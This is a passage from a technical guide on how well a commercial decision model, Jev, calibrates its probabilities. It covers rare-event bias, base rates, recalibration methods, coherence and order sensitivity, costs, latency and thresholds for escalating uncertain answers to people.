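The errors were uneven across the confidence scale. Jev gave 41% of the messages a confidence of 1.0, and nearly all of those answers were right. But of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% were right, so a program would have been wrong to treat them as probably correct. Banking77's overlapping intents probably explain part of this, as Jev may have picked an intent that a person would also accept, though a bank's own categories may well overlap too.

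In 6.2% of the messages, Jev gave the correct intent a probability of exactly 0. A program that falls back on Jev's second choice can't fix these errors, because the correct intent isn't anywhere in the ranking.

### Rare events in police reports

In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026), at Texas State University, had Jev answer up to 27 questions about each of 195,857 police accounts of crashes in Texas. Most of the true answers are no. Officers write a short account of each crash they report, which may mention that a driver fell asleep or that the car skidded on a wet road. The official form has no field for some of these details, and officers often leave other fields blank. Human coders then made 2,416 judgements about what the accounts said, without seeing Jev's answers.

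Jev's decisions agreed well with the coders', with an F1 of 0.908, but its probabilities were too high. They averaged 4.8%, while the true rate was 2.7%, as estimated from the coders' judgements, weighted to represent all the accounts. A road safety office that added up the probabilities to estimate how many crashes involved factors such as a sleepy driver or a phone would overcount by about 80%.

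The ECE was 0.0231, lower than on most of the Bonn datasets. But the answer is yes only about 2.7% of the time here, so a model that always answered 0 would have an ECE of about 0.027. A model can get a small ECE on rare events just by always giving low probabilities, so these ECEs can't be compared with ECEs from tasks where yes and no are equally common.

Rafe and Das also measured whether the probabilities were extreme enough. For this they used the log-odds, or logit, of a probability:

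logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about −2.2 for 0.1. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, a line relating their logits to the logits of the true rates has a slope of 1. An overconfident model has a slope below 1, because the true rates are closer to 0.5 than its probabilities. Jev's slope was 1.63, so the true rates were further from 0.5 than its probabilities. The slope alone would turn a probability of 0.9 into 0.97 and a probability of 0.1 into 0.03.

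This is the opposite of the overconfidence in the search and banking tests. It also helps explain the overcounting, because nearly all the probabilities for rare events are low, and shifting a low probability toward the middle makes it too high. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* mentions another test, by Sharma and colleagues, in which Jev was underconfident on artificial examples labelled using written policies.

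Jev's probabilities have only two decimals, which is too few for very rare events. The lowest probability it gave to these yes/no questions was 0.01, although it can give exactly 0 to an option in a choice. If one report in a thousand mentions a pregnancy, 0.01 is ten times too high for the typical report. When asked about pregnancy in 150,000 reports, Jev gave a probability above 0.5 to only 0.116% of them, but its average probability was 1.179%. Four-fifths of that average came from reports at the 0.01 minimum. Improving the model's judgement could not fix this unless TypeSafe also returned more decimals.

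Rafe and Das also gave the coders' sample to two large commercial-grade LLMs. One was calibrated as delivered and the other, like Jev, was not. They conclude that calibration has to be checked for each model and can't be inferred from whether the model is a decision model or an LLM.

### Molas's argument

The direction of the error differs between these tests, which fits Molas's argument that calibration depends on the data as well as the model. The same message can be more likely to be spam at one company than at another, even though Jev gives it the same probability at both.

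Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 emails a company receives are spam, and short offers with a link make up 14% of the spam and 6% of the ordinary mail. That is 70 spam messages and 30 ordinary ones, so 70% of the short offers are spam, and a model that gives them a 0.7 probability of being spam is calibrated.

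At a second company, only 50 of 1,000 emails are spam. If spam and ordinary mail otherwise look the same as before, the short offers still make up 14% of the spam and 6% of the rest, which is 7 spam messages and 57 ordinary ones. About 11% of these 64 emails are spam, but the model still gives each one a 0.7 probability of being spam.

In general, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of spam before reading the message by the strength of the evidence in it:

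odds after reading = odds before reading × P(message | spam) / P(message | not spam)

The evidence multiplies the odds by 0.14 / 0.06 = 7/3 at both companies. At the first company the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 7 to 3, which is a probability of 0.7. At the second they start at 1 to 19 and end at 7 to 57, a probability of 0.11. An answer of 0.99 from a model calibrated for the first company would mean a probability of 0.84 at the second.

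The argument is sound, and it applies to any model that has no information about where a message comes from, including a spam filter that one company trains and another uses. Jev's probabilities may still be quite accurate for a company whose data resembles the data Jev was trained on, as they were on about half of the Bonn choice datasets. The title of the post, *Jev can't be calibrated*, is therefore too strong, though in the text Molas makes the narrower claim that calibration "can't hold in general".

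*Confidence Is Not a Promise* offers some evidence that base rates matter in practice. It compares Jev with versions of Laya, an open decision model, that were trained further on the same kind of requests as the test. The analysis attributes their advantage over Jev to having learned how often each intent occurs, which Jev had no way to learn.

Jev's probabilities can also become less reliable when the language changes. The same study set a threshold for Jev on English requests to a voice assistant, so that 95% of the answers above it would be right. Accuracy above that threshold reached 95% in only 8 of 51 other language settings. The requests are translations of one another, so the intents are about equally common in each language. Jev's weaker understanding of some languages, without a large enough drop in its probabilities, is therefore a likelier cause than base rates. The study also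 cites work by Fadli and colleagues on regional languages of Indonesia, where Jev's calibration error didn't grow but its probabilities became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A company can address Molas's objection by including the base rate in the request, for instance by writing in the state that about 5% of the messages to this address are spam. The two companies then send Jev different text, so it can give them different answers. This only helps if Jev uses the figure correctly, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Molas mentions posts on Twitter in which Jev gave a probability of 0.92 that a fair coin would land heads. Islam cites a test with 400 rolls of a fair die, in which Jev predicted a one every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19% of the time. In both cases the question contained enough information to work out the correct probability,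 so unfamiliar data can't explain the errors.

These are unusual questions to ask a decision model, and they don't prove that Jev would ignore a sentence about spam rates. A company can test this by sending Jev the same labelled messages with and without the sentence. But once it has labelled messages, it can also correct the probabilities directly, as Molas recommends.

### Correcting the scale

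The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, T. JevLite's developers used this method. Jev doesn't return its scores, but a customer can get the same result by raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing each result by their total. With T = 2, this means taking square roots before dividing, so probabilities of 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05 become 0.51, 0.35 and 0.14. Values of T above 1 correct overconfidence, and values below 1 correct underconfidence.

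A program finds T by trying different values on answers that people have checked and keeping the one with the lowest logarithmic penalty. This takes few labels because there is only one number to find. Islam needed 50 labels to reduce the typical ECE on the remaining banking messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 reduced it only to 0.058. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical guide that uses Laya, found that about 10 labelled examples for each group of questions were enough to get close to the best result possible with a temperature.

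A single temperature can't remove the kind of error that remained in Islam's test, which was about two-thirds of the original. The exact zeros and ones are part of the problem, since any power of 0 is still 0 and a probability of 1 doesn't change either. The program has to replace the zeros with a small number before it can calculate the penalty.

A single temperature also can't correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) explains this problem for data sources that share a temperature. If Jev is overconfident on a company's choices and underconfident on its nouls, the two need separate temperatures. Temperature scaling can also do harm when the probabilities are already good. In *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), it raised the benchmark scores of several open decision models by about three or four points but lowered Jev's.

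For a yes/no question, temperature scaling always leaves 0.5 at 0.5, so it can't correct for spam being rarer than the model assumes. Platt scaling can, because it has two parameters:

logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b

Here p is Jev's probability and p′ is the corrected one. The number a stretches or squeezes the scale, as a temperature does, and b moves all the probabilities up or down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes temperature scaling as the special case in which b is zero. The correction for the second company's spam only shifts the probabilities, with a = 1 and b = ln(1/19) = −2.94. Applied to 0.7, it gives 0.11, as Bayes' rule does. A company doesn't need to know its own spam rate or the one Jev's probabilities seem to be based on, because it can estimate a and b from labelled messages.

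In the Laya guide, Platt scaling became better than temperature scaling at about 40 labels per group, with an average ECE of 0.046 instead of 0.078. Molas suggests a few hundred labels. Zhuang and colleagues fitted a correction to 2,257 labels from the 2019 TREC evaluation, which reduced Jev's ECE on the 2021 data from 0.211 to 0.100. Correction also nearly removed the effect of the question's wording. Eight versions of the question had produced very different Brier scores, but a separate correction for each brought them all to between about 0.147 and 0.156.

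Rafe and Das used half of their crash reports to fit the correction and the other half to test it, and the ECE fell from 0.0231 to 0.0069. Labelling took each coder about 3.4 hours. Fitting a separate correction for each of 11 questions helped for all but vehicle defects. Five other questions had fewer than 20 yeses among the labels, too few for a correction of their own. For rare events, the number of yeses limits the method. If the answer is yes for one report in 500, a random sample would need about 10,000 reports to contain 20 yeses, so it makes sense to have people check more of the reports that Jev rates highly and then weight the results.

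More flexible methods need more labels. Histogram binning, for example, replaces every probability in a bin with the share of answers in that bin that were right. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) shows that the number of labels this method needs grows with the number of bins, while scaling methods such as Platt's need roughly as many as histogram binning would with a single bin. For either kind of method, halving the error takes about four times as many labels. The paper also finds that scaled models are less well calibrated than researchers report, because sorting the answers into bins hides some of the error.

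A correction fitted to one set of data can fail on another, for the reason Molas gives. When Zhuang and colleagues applied their TREC correction to four other search collections, Jev's average ECE rose from 0.175 to 0.206, though the penalty for confident mistakes fell on all four. Dinzinger and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to a collection with about one relevant passage per query, then used it on TREC queries, which have many more. The corrected probabilities were far too low, and a program that kept only passages above 0.5 would have missed most of the relevant ones.

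Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how the program uses the probabilities. It makes no difference to sorting, since Platt scaling with a positive a never changes the order. It matters more when the program has to decide how many passages to show, because the sum of the probabilities estimates how many are relevant. Zhuang and colleagues used this sum to set the length of each list of results. Always showing ten passages gave an average F1 of 0.506. Choosing the length with Jev's raw, overconfident probabilities raised it to 0.618, and correcting them first with the 2,257 labels raised it to 0.638.

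## Whether the answers stay the same when the question is rephrased

Suppose a support program sends Jev two nouls about the same ticket: whether the customer is asking for a refund, and whether it is true that the customer is not asking for one. Exactly one of the two is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. But Jev answers each question in isolation, so they may not.

Jev might return 0.7 when asked whether a customer is requesting a refund and 0.6 when asked whether the customer is not. A program that drafts a refund when the first answer is above 0.5 and closes the ticket when the second is above 0.5 would then do both. Dropping one of the questions only hides the contradiction. A developer who kept the first question would see a 70% chance of a refund request, while one who kept the second would subtract 0.6 from 1 and see a 40% chance.

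Mathematicians call a set of probabilities coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Betting on incoherent probabilities can lead to a guaranteed loss. For example, someone who trusted both answers might pay 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the customer wants a refund, and 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if not. They would spend $1.30 and get back exactly $1 in either case.

### Why calibration doesn't prevent this

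Calibration compares probabilities with results over many tickets, whereas coherence concerns several answers about one ticket. A model can be perfectly calibrated on both refund questions and still contradict itself on every ticket, as in this invented example:

| Tickets | Customers who want a refund | Answer to "wants a refund" | Answer to "doesn't want a refund" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
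| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The answers to the first question are calibrated, since 70% of the customers in the first group and 10% in the second want a refund. The answers to the second question are also calibrated, since they are always 0.6 and 120 of the 200 customers (60%) don't want a refund. Each customer's two answers add up to 1 on average, but not for any individual customer.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested how far Jev departs from coherence. They used 100 pairs of sentences, where the second may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither, and 60 medical research questions for which the evidence supports yes, no or neither. Each item has three labels, exactly one of which applies. The researchers asked whether each label applies, whether it doesn't, and whether one of the other two does, plus one choice question covering all three. This kind of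 test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the rules of probability determine how the ten answers must relate to one another.

The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Over 480 such pairs, Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average, of which random variation between identical requests would explain only about 0.013. On the same questions, the open LLM Qwen3.8-27B was off by 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities from its first token, and by 0.122 when it wrote them out as text.

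Jev gave both the statement and its negation more than 0.5 in 31 of the 480 pairs, mostly when its confidence was low. The average miss was 0.142 when its first answer was between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.018 when that answer was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. A program that acts only on answers above 0.9 would therefore rarely run into this contradiction, while one that acts on answers above 0.5 would do so more often.

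The errors add up when a program asks about several labels separately. Jev's three probabilities for "this label applies" averaged 0.380 instead of one-third, so their sum averaged 1.14. It was above 1 for 159 of the 160 items. The Bonn test with 28 emotions showed the same tendency on a larger scale. If exactly one label can apply, a choice question avoids the excess because its probabilities always sum to 1.

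But switching to a choice question also changes the probabilities. For the same label, the noul and the choice differed by 0.09 on average, and rescaling the nouls to sum to 1 did not bring them closer. TypeSafe warns in its documentation that answers to separate questions may not agree, and advises against reusing a threshold from one question type for another. Li and colleagues likewise recommend not mixing question types in one rule. Some of the differences they measured may reflect ordinary sensitivity to wording rather than trouble with logic, since two descriptions of the same negation ("not X" and "Y or Z") gave results that differed by 0.06.

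They also found that sending all ten questions in one request changed Jev's answers no more than sending the same question twice did. That supports TypeSafe's claim that Jev evaluates each question in isolation.

### When the true probability is known

Li and colleagues could show that two answers conflict, but not which one was closer to the truth, because that requires knowing the right probability for each question. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, built a synthetic dataset, Sys1Cal-v1, in which the right probability follows from the text. One question is about an object drawn at random from 800 of one kind and 200 of another. The probability that it is of the first kind is 0.8.

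The dataset has 92 such problems, from plainly stated odds to repeated uses of Bayes' rule. Most appear in several equivalent versions, such as a table, a ratio, a sentence, or the same numbers with irrelevant details added, which makes 365 versions in total. Porcedda put each version to Jev ten times as a noul, as a choice between "False" and "True", and as a score on ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true". The score counts as a probability once it is divided by 9, the number of the top level. The measure is the overlap between Jev's average answer p̂ and the true probability p*:

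overlap = 1 − |p̂ − p*|

| Question type | Average overlap | Average difference between equivalent versions |
|---|---|---|
| Noul | 0.918 | 0.044 |
| Score | 0.886 | 0.066 |
| Choice | 0.764 | 0.100 |

The nouls were off by about 8 percentage points on average and the choices by nearly 24. Choices were also the most sensitive to how the problem was written. In the Bonn benchmark, however, choices were better calibrated than nouls. The tasks probably explain the difference. In a film review, the text usually makes the answer clear, and the probability reflects how well Jev understood it. Porcedda's texts describe a chance event, and Jev has to report the odds. Few companies need a model to report such odds, so the Bonn results are the better guide for sorting tickets.

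Jev's choices leaned towards "True", especially when the true probability was above one-half. Porcedda suggests that Jev behaves as if it had a third option, "I don't know", whose probability is left out of the answer. For example, if the hidden probabilities were 0.400 for "True", 0.367 for "I don't know" and 0.233 for "False", dropping "I don't know" and rescaling the rest would give 0.400 / (0.400 + 0.233) = 0.632 for "True".

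Reversing this calculation raised the average overlap for choices from 0.764 to 0.880. It can also change a decision. In Porcedda's example, a wrong action costs 100 and asking a person costs 45. With the raw answer of 0.632, the program acts as if the statement were true, because that has the lowest expected cost, 36.8. With the corrected answer of 0.400, acting as if it were false has the lowest expected cost, 40. If the program instead treats the uncertain part as unknown, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.400 to 0.767. Either action could then have an expected cost of 60 or more, so the program should ask a person.

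This correction isn't ready for general use. Porcedda fitted it to the same problems used to test it, and the hidden third option only describes Jev's behavior; no one has found it inside the model. The order of the options may partly explain that behavior, because "True" comes second in Porcedda's sample question and other tests show that Jev can favor the second option.

### Fifty rules for 21 open models

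Software engineers use metamorphic testing to find errors without knowing the right answers. They change an input in a way that should either leave the output the same or change it predictably, then check whether the output is as expected. Feng applied this method to 21 open decision models in a benchmark called JevBench, which is unrelated to the public leaderboard of the same name. Jev itself was not among the models.

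Feng's benchmark uses 240 invented cases, such as customer emails and security incidents, and 50 rules. The reported version tests each rule 24 times, for 1,200 tests in all, and a model passes a test if its probabilities are within 0.05 of what the rule requires. If a model gives 0.60 to "a feature is failing" and 0.70 to "the customer changed a setting", for example, it can't give more than 0.60 to both being true. An answer of 0.66 would break the rule by 0.06 and fail. These are the average scores of the 21 models:

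| What the rule requires | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Other questions in the request don't affect an answer | 97 |
| Adding or removing an unrelated option leaves the balance among the others unchanged | 75.5 |
| A stronger claim is never more probable than a weaker one | 75.1 |
| Rewording, reordering or renaming leaves the answer unchanged | 74.0 |
| Probabilities of related events add up correctly | 36.8 |

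Negation was the biggest problem. When Feng put a stock phrase such as "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?" in front of a question, the two probabilities summed to 1 in only 7% of tests. In most of the failures, both were above one-half or both below it. Natural negations passed more often, but still only 42% of the time, and few developers would use the clumsy stock phrasing. The models also did badly when Feng asked about the same event through different question types. The probability from a noul asking whether an option was right matched that option's probability in the choice in only 8% of tests.

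Nineteen models passed every test of whether other questions affect an answer. The other two put several questions into the same text, so each question is part of the input when the model answers the others. Reversing the order of the questions left the answers unchanged in 4% of tests for one of these models and 13% for the other. A developer who adds a question when using either model could change the answers to the existing ones.

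A model can score high on coherence without being useful. The 21 models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 overall, but a dummy that ignores the text and gives every answer the same probability scored 89.4. Its answers are useless, but giving one-half to a statement and one-half to its negation is perfectly coherent. The most accurate model, OneJev-4B, came only tenth in coherence. Feng suggests training models on sets of related questions so that their answers fit together, but has not tested this.

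### The order of the options

A program often lists its options in the order a database returns them, so the order shouldn't affect the decision. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go et al., 2026) tested ten decision models, including Jev and the one behind OpenAI's Decisions API. It compared each model's average accuracy with its worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as right only if the model gets it right in every order tested.

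On difficult exam questions, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy by this measure. The loss grew with the number of options. On one dataset of customer requests, OpenAI's model lost 2.2% with four options and 55.8% with 151. Some of that growth comes from the measure, because the researchers tried as many orders as there were options, so a model had to answer a question with 151 options correctly in 151 orders, compared with four for a question with four options.

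A single change of order affects Jev's decisions much less. For *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026), Zhang, Ye and Zha asked several models to classify rows of data, then repeated each request with the options renamed or reordered. Any one such change altered between 2% and 8% of the decisions of Jev and two open models. Reversing the options changed 23% of the decisions of OpenAI's model, nearly always in favor of the option now listed first. That model gave the same decision every time it received an identical request, so sending the same request twice is a poor test of reliability.

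Liu and colleagues compared eight remedies on a small model of their own, which lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy in the worst case. One remedy was to ask the question with the options in several random orders and average the probabilities. Two orders reduced the loss to 7.0 points, four to 5.0 and eight to 3.5, but eight orders take eight times the computation. Training on reshuffled options barely helped. Correcting the output for a general preference for certain positions did not help much either, probably because the effect of order differs from question to question.

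The best remedy was tree attention, which changes how the model reads the request. The model processes each option using the ticket and the question but not the other options, and all options start at the same position number, so it has no information about which came first. This removed the effect of order completely in a single pass and left average accuracy unchanged. Tree attention is available to developers of open models but not to Jev's customers, who can instead average the results from a few different orders when a decision matters enough to pay for it several times.

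### Claims about the text and other details

Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) found that the order of the options was one of the smaller influences on models' answers in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*. They collected 702,000 judgments on 9,000 items from Jev, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. The models picked the funnier of two jokes, the more helpful of two replies or the better of two summaries, and also rated single texts. The researchers kept the texts the same and changed only what surrounded them.

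The table shows, in percentage points, how four such changes affect the probability that a model picks a text. Each range covers the three tasks, and a negative number means the change made the text less likely to be picked.

| Change | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers supposedly preferred it, instead of the other text | 12.7 to 13.7 | 4.4 to 7.1 | 19.1 to 27.8 |
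| A person supposedly wrote it, instead of an AI | 3.4 to 13.7 | −0.2 to 32.1 | 3.8 to 9.0 |
| Its label is B instead of A | −1.6 to 3.9 | −8.6 to 8.2 | −1.5 to −0.4 |
| It comes first instead of second | −6.1 to −2.3 | −0.1 to 0.0 | −4.4 to 4.6 |

The claim about what previous readers preferred had the most consistent effect. The researchers told the models that 80% of previous readers preferred one text and 20% the other, then swapped the figures. This changed Jev's pick in 16% to 22% of pairs, compared with 2% to 3% when they repeated the same request. It changed up to 40% of Perplexity Decider's picks, though that model almost never changed its pick on an identical request.

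These requests told the models to judge only the text, so an influence this large is a fault, even though a person might reasonably consider other readers' opinions when guessing which joke is funnier. This matters for real software because the state often contains more than the text being judged. For example, a ticket might include a customer rating or a note from an earlier system. A developer who wants Jev to ignore such information should leave it out instead of relying on an instruction.

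Changing the order of the options had little effect on Clef Flash, possibly because code sorts them before the model reads them. Zhang and colleagues note that Cloudflare's released code for the related model Clef does this. If Clef Flash sorts the options by label, its apparent preference for A or B could be a preference for a position in the list.

A model asked which of two texts is worse should pick the one it didn't pick when asked which is better. Clef Flash often failed to do this, and on 68% of the pairs of replies it picked the same reply as both more and less helpful. Jev did better when the question was reversed. Its agreement with human judges fell by 4.5 points on summaries and did not clearly change on the other two tasks.

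Changing the rating scale moved Jev's scores but hardly changed its rankings. With seven levels instead of four, its ratings of headlines' funniness fell by 7.6% of the scale's length. This would barely affect a program that sorts headlines by score, but one that publishes everything above a fixed score would need a new threshold. Agrawal and Mamidi offer no correction for any of these effects, but advise developers to test each one on their own task.

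The wording of the question can matter more than the order of the options. In *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026), OpenAI's decision model predicted the choices of travelers in a survey. Its predictions matched 51.4% of the choices under one wording, 62.4% under another and 63.9% under a third. The effect of option order also depended on the wording and was relatively small under the best one.

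Sun and colleagues recommend replacing misleading option names with neutral ones and putting the meaning in the definition. With Jev, random strings such as `xg6a6` worked as well as `0` and `1`, and both gave about the same accuracy as "yes" and "no". This advice doesn't suit every model. Replacing the names with letters cut the accuracy of the open model Laya from 56.4% to 27.8% on questions with three or more options.

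Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, showed that deliberate manipulation of the requests sent to Jev can change the final decision too.

Jev's decisions can also vary with how a program writes out a row of a data table, which may be as a list, a sentence or a set of named values, with the columns in any order. Zhang and colleagues tried six such rewrites and found that Jev's decision changed under at least one of them for 34% of the rows. The other six models, including ordinary LLMs, were about as sensitive. Accuracy often hardly changed, because the rewrites corrected about as many answers as they made wrong, so a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the changed decisions.

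Jev's probabilities help identify which decisions are likely to change when the question is rephrased. Among the quarter of rows with the highest top probabilities, the rewrites changed only 0.9% of Jev's decisions.

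## What a decision costs and when to pass it on

Jev's least certain answers are the most likely to change when a developer rephrases the question, and on most tasks they are also the most likely to be wrong. A program can therefore act on the confident answers and pass the others to a larger model or a person. Engineers call this escalation. How many answers to pass on depends on Jev's fee, the price of a second opinion and the cost of a mistake.

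### Why TypeSafe charges only for reading

An LLM can read a whole prompt at once because all the tokens already exist. The graphics card loads the model's parameters from memory and applies them to every token together. Writing is slower because each new token depends on the one before it, so the card has to reload all the parameters each time. Qwen3.8-27B has almost 28 billion parameters, which take up about 56 gigabytes at two bytes each. A card that reads two terabytes a second takes 28 milliseconds to load them, so writing twenty tokens takes a little over half a second.

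Bartlett (2026) points out in *What Is Jev, and Can You Run One on Your Own GPU?* that an LLM writes about twenty tokens when a program needs a single word in JSON, because it also has to write the brackets, the quotation marks and the field name. Bartlett's estimate for a model of this size is also half a second.

A provider can process many customers' requests together, so that each load of the parameters serves all of them. This lowers the cost of each written token but doesn't shorten the wait. Almeida says output usually costs about five times as much as input. Jev writes no tokens, so TypeSafe has almost no output to charge for. It charges $0.042 per million input tokens, including the questions and option descriptions.

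Deußer and colleagues paid $9.15 to send 217.9 million tokens in the Bonn benchmark, which matches this price of $0.042 per million. The average request had 630 tokens, so a thousand requests cost 2.6 cents. Asking many questions in one request reduces the cost further. A request with 28 yes/no questions about emotions averaged 765 tokens, compared with 559 for a request with a single question. Asking the 28 questions separately would have used more than 15,000 tokens.

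Prices per token can mislead because models divide text into tokens differently. Qwen read only 135 million tokens for the same benchmark, and Jev's price works out to about $0.068 per million of those tokens. The Qwen run took 17.4 hours on an A100 graphics card, so it would have been cheaper than Jev only if the card cost less than 53 cents an hour. Gemma took 6.4 hours on a cheaper card, the A40, and would have broken even at $1.43 an hour. The Bonn team warns that these times depend on hardware and software and give only a rough idea of what an open model costs to run.

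Parikh compares Jev with GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest LLMs, on 400,000 requests of 250 input tokens each. If the LLM produces 50 tokens per answer, it costs $13 and Jev costs $4.20. At GPT-5 nano's list prices, $5 of the $13 is for input and $8 is for output, so Jev's advantage comes almost entirely from the output. If the LLM produced one token per answer, it would cost about $5.16. Almeida's launch post gives the input price of existing LLMs as $0.20 to $10 per million tokens, which excludes models as cheap as GPT-5 nano.

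Other comparisons also show that the saving depends on which model Jev replaces. On the Jevals boards, a thousand decisions cost $0.029 to $0.043 with Jev and $0.023 to $1.50 with six LLMs, so the cheapest LLM cost about the same as Jev. *Jev-class models* (2026), a public ranking by Benchmark Heaven, lists $0.040 for Jev, $0.242 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.594 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

TypeSafe concedes that it can't prove its price is unsubsidised, though it expects the price to fall. A developer whose product makes sense only at four cents per thousand decisions should work out what happens if the price rises.

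### How much faster Jev is

Almeida says Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds and is 40 to 200 times faster than LLMs of similar intelligence on suitable questions. Independent tests have generally found a smaller difference. On the Jevals boards, Jev's median response time was 0.44 to 0.48 seconds, while the medians of the six LLMs ranged from 0.53 to 2.21 seconds. That makes Jev 1.1 to 5 times as fast.

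Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, found a larger gap. They sent the same 120 judgement tasks to Jev and twelve hosted LLMs, and asked every model for only a label and probabilities. The LLMs that can reason before answering mostly did so at a low setting. These are some of the results:

| Model | Fee per 1,000 judgements | Median response time |
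|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | $0.044 | 0.15 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | 0.55 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.51 | 0.87 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $5.89 | 2.28 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | 1.89 s |

Jev was 13 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and 277 times cheaper, but only about four times as fast as GPT-4.1 mini and nine times cheaper. The slowest LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a median response time of 3.14 seconds, 21 times Jev's. Jev was also more predictable, answering 95% of requests within 0.24 seconds, compared with 3.86 seconds for GPT-6. This matters if a customer is waiting for a page to load, because people notice the slow requests.

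TypeSafe gets a larger ratio partly because of what it compares Jev with. The launch post gives the response time of leading LLMs as "3 to 329 seconds", but much of that range comes from differences between tasks. Fronset's *Sizing LLM Latency Budgets* reports measurements from a company that compares models, in which Qwen 3.8 Max takes 3.6 seconds to identify a language and 346 seconds to write an analysis with references. Only the first is a task for Jev, so a fair comparison should leave out the second.

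Newer LLMs can answer short questions quickly. Fronset's *Inference Latency Benchmarking* (October 2026) reports 0.86 seconds for GPT-5.4 Nano to identify a language and 2.0 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5 to choose between social media posts. Fronset's *Sizing LLM Latency Budgets* reports 3.6 seconds for Claude Opus 5.5 to score one piece of content, but 14 seconds for GLM-5.3 to do the same. Fronset didn't test Jev on these tasks, but 14 seconds is 93 times the median that the Carnegie Mellon team measured for Jev, so a developer who replaces a slow LLM could well get a speed-up in TypeSafe's range.

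Response time also depends on the distance to the server. TypeSafe measured its published times mostly from laptops on the US West Coast, where its servers are. The Bonn team sent its requests from Germany, and a signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel from there to California and back. Their mean response time was 0.36 seconds. A fixed delay shrinks the ratio between a fast model's response time and a slow one's. If the network added 0.3 seconds to both Jev's 0.15 seconds and GPT-6's 1.89, Jev would be about five times as fast instead of about 13.

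Some of the speed comes from how a company runs a model rather than from the model. Tang and Zheng describe Visual Jev, an open model for images that processes a picture once and then answers 32 questions about it together. This took about a ninth as much time per question as answering them one after another, though answering a single question became slower. The same method could speed up an ordinary LLM when a program reads the probabilities of its options directly.

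Programs that need answers within a few dozen milliseconds can't rely on a distant server. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026), which considers decision models for managing mobile networks, lists the open model Laya's stated time as about 33 milliseconds per forward pass. That figure excludes network delay, but a company that runs Laya on its own machine may have almost none.

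### When to act on an answer

Suppose that sending a ticket to the wrong team costs a company $2 in wasted time, and that having a person read the ticket costs $0.20. If Jev's answer has a probability p of being right, acting on it will cost (1 − p) × $2 on average. Assuming that the person always gets it right, the program should act if:

(1 − p) × cost of an error ≤ cost of passing the question on

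Solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ 1 − cost of passing the question on / cost of an error

With these prices, the threshold is 1 − 0.20 / 2 = 0.90. The formula comes from Chow's reject rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970.

The ticket about the failed payouts had a 97% probability of belonging with billing. If an error costs $2, acting on that answer has an expected cost of 0.03 × $2, or 6 cents, so it isn't worth paying 20 cents for a person to check it. If an error cost $20, the probability would need to be at least 0.99 to skip the check, so a person should read the ticket. If an error cost 15 cents, a check would never be worthwhile because it would cost more than the error. The rule uses the probability of the answer, not Jev's separate confidence number, which depends on how many options there are.

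A yes/no question has two thresholds because the two possible mistakes can have different costs. Suppose a program checks messages for prompt injections. Blocking a harmless message costs $2, letting an attack through costs $10, and a review still costs $0.20. The program should block a message if the probability of an attack is at least 1 − 0.20 / 2 = 0.90, and let it through only if the probability is at most 0.20 / 10 = 0.02. A person should review everything in between.

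If nobody is available to review messages, the program should block when (1 − p) × $2 is less than p × $10, which is when p is above one-sixth. The usual threshold of 0.5 is right only when both mistakes cost the same.

### What a wrong probability costs

Chow's rule works only if p is the real chance that the answer is right. In the search test by Zhuang and colleagues, only 66% of the passages that Jev rated above 0.9 were relevant. Suppose Jev were also right on only 66% of the tickets to which it gave a probability of 0.90. A company that acted on a thousand of them would expect 100 errors, costing $200, the same as having a person read them all, but it would get 340 errors instead, costing $680. At 66% accuracy, acting costs less than having a person read the ticket only if an error costs less than $0.20 / 0.34, or about 59 cents.

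Probabilities that are too low also waste money, but less. In the Texas crash reports, the true rates were more extreme than Jev's probabilities, so answers with a probability of 0.89 might have been right about 97% of the time. Reviewing such an answer would cost 20 cents, while acting on it would cost about 6 cents on average. An unnecessary review wastes at most 20 cents, but acting on a wrong answer costs $1.80 more than reviewing it. A company that hasn't tested Jev's probabilities on its own data should therefore start with a higher threshold than the formula gives.

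When it does test them, it should check the answers close to the threshold as well as the overall accuracy above it. Jev gives many answers a probability of 1.0, and nearly all of those may be right, so the overall accuracy above 0.90 can look good even if the answers at 0.91 are unreliable.

### How well confidence sorts the answers

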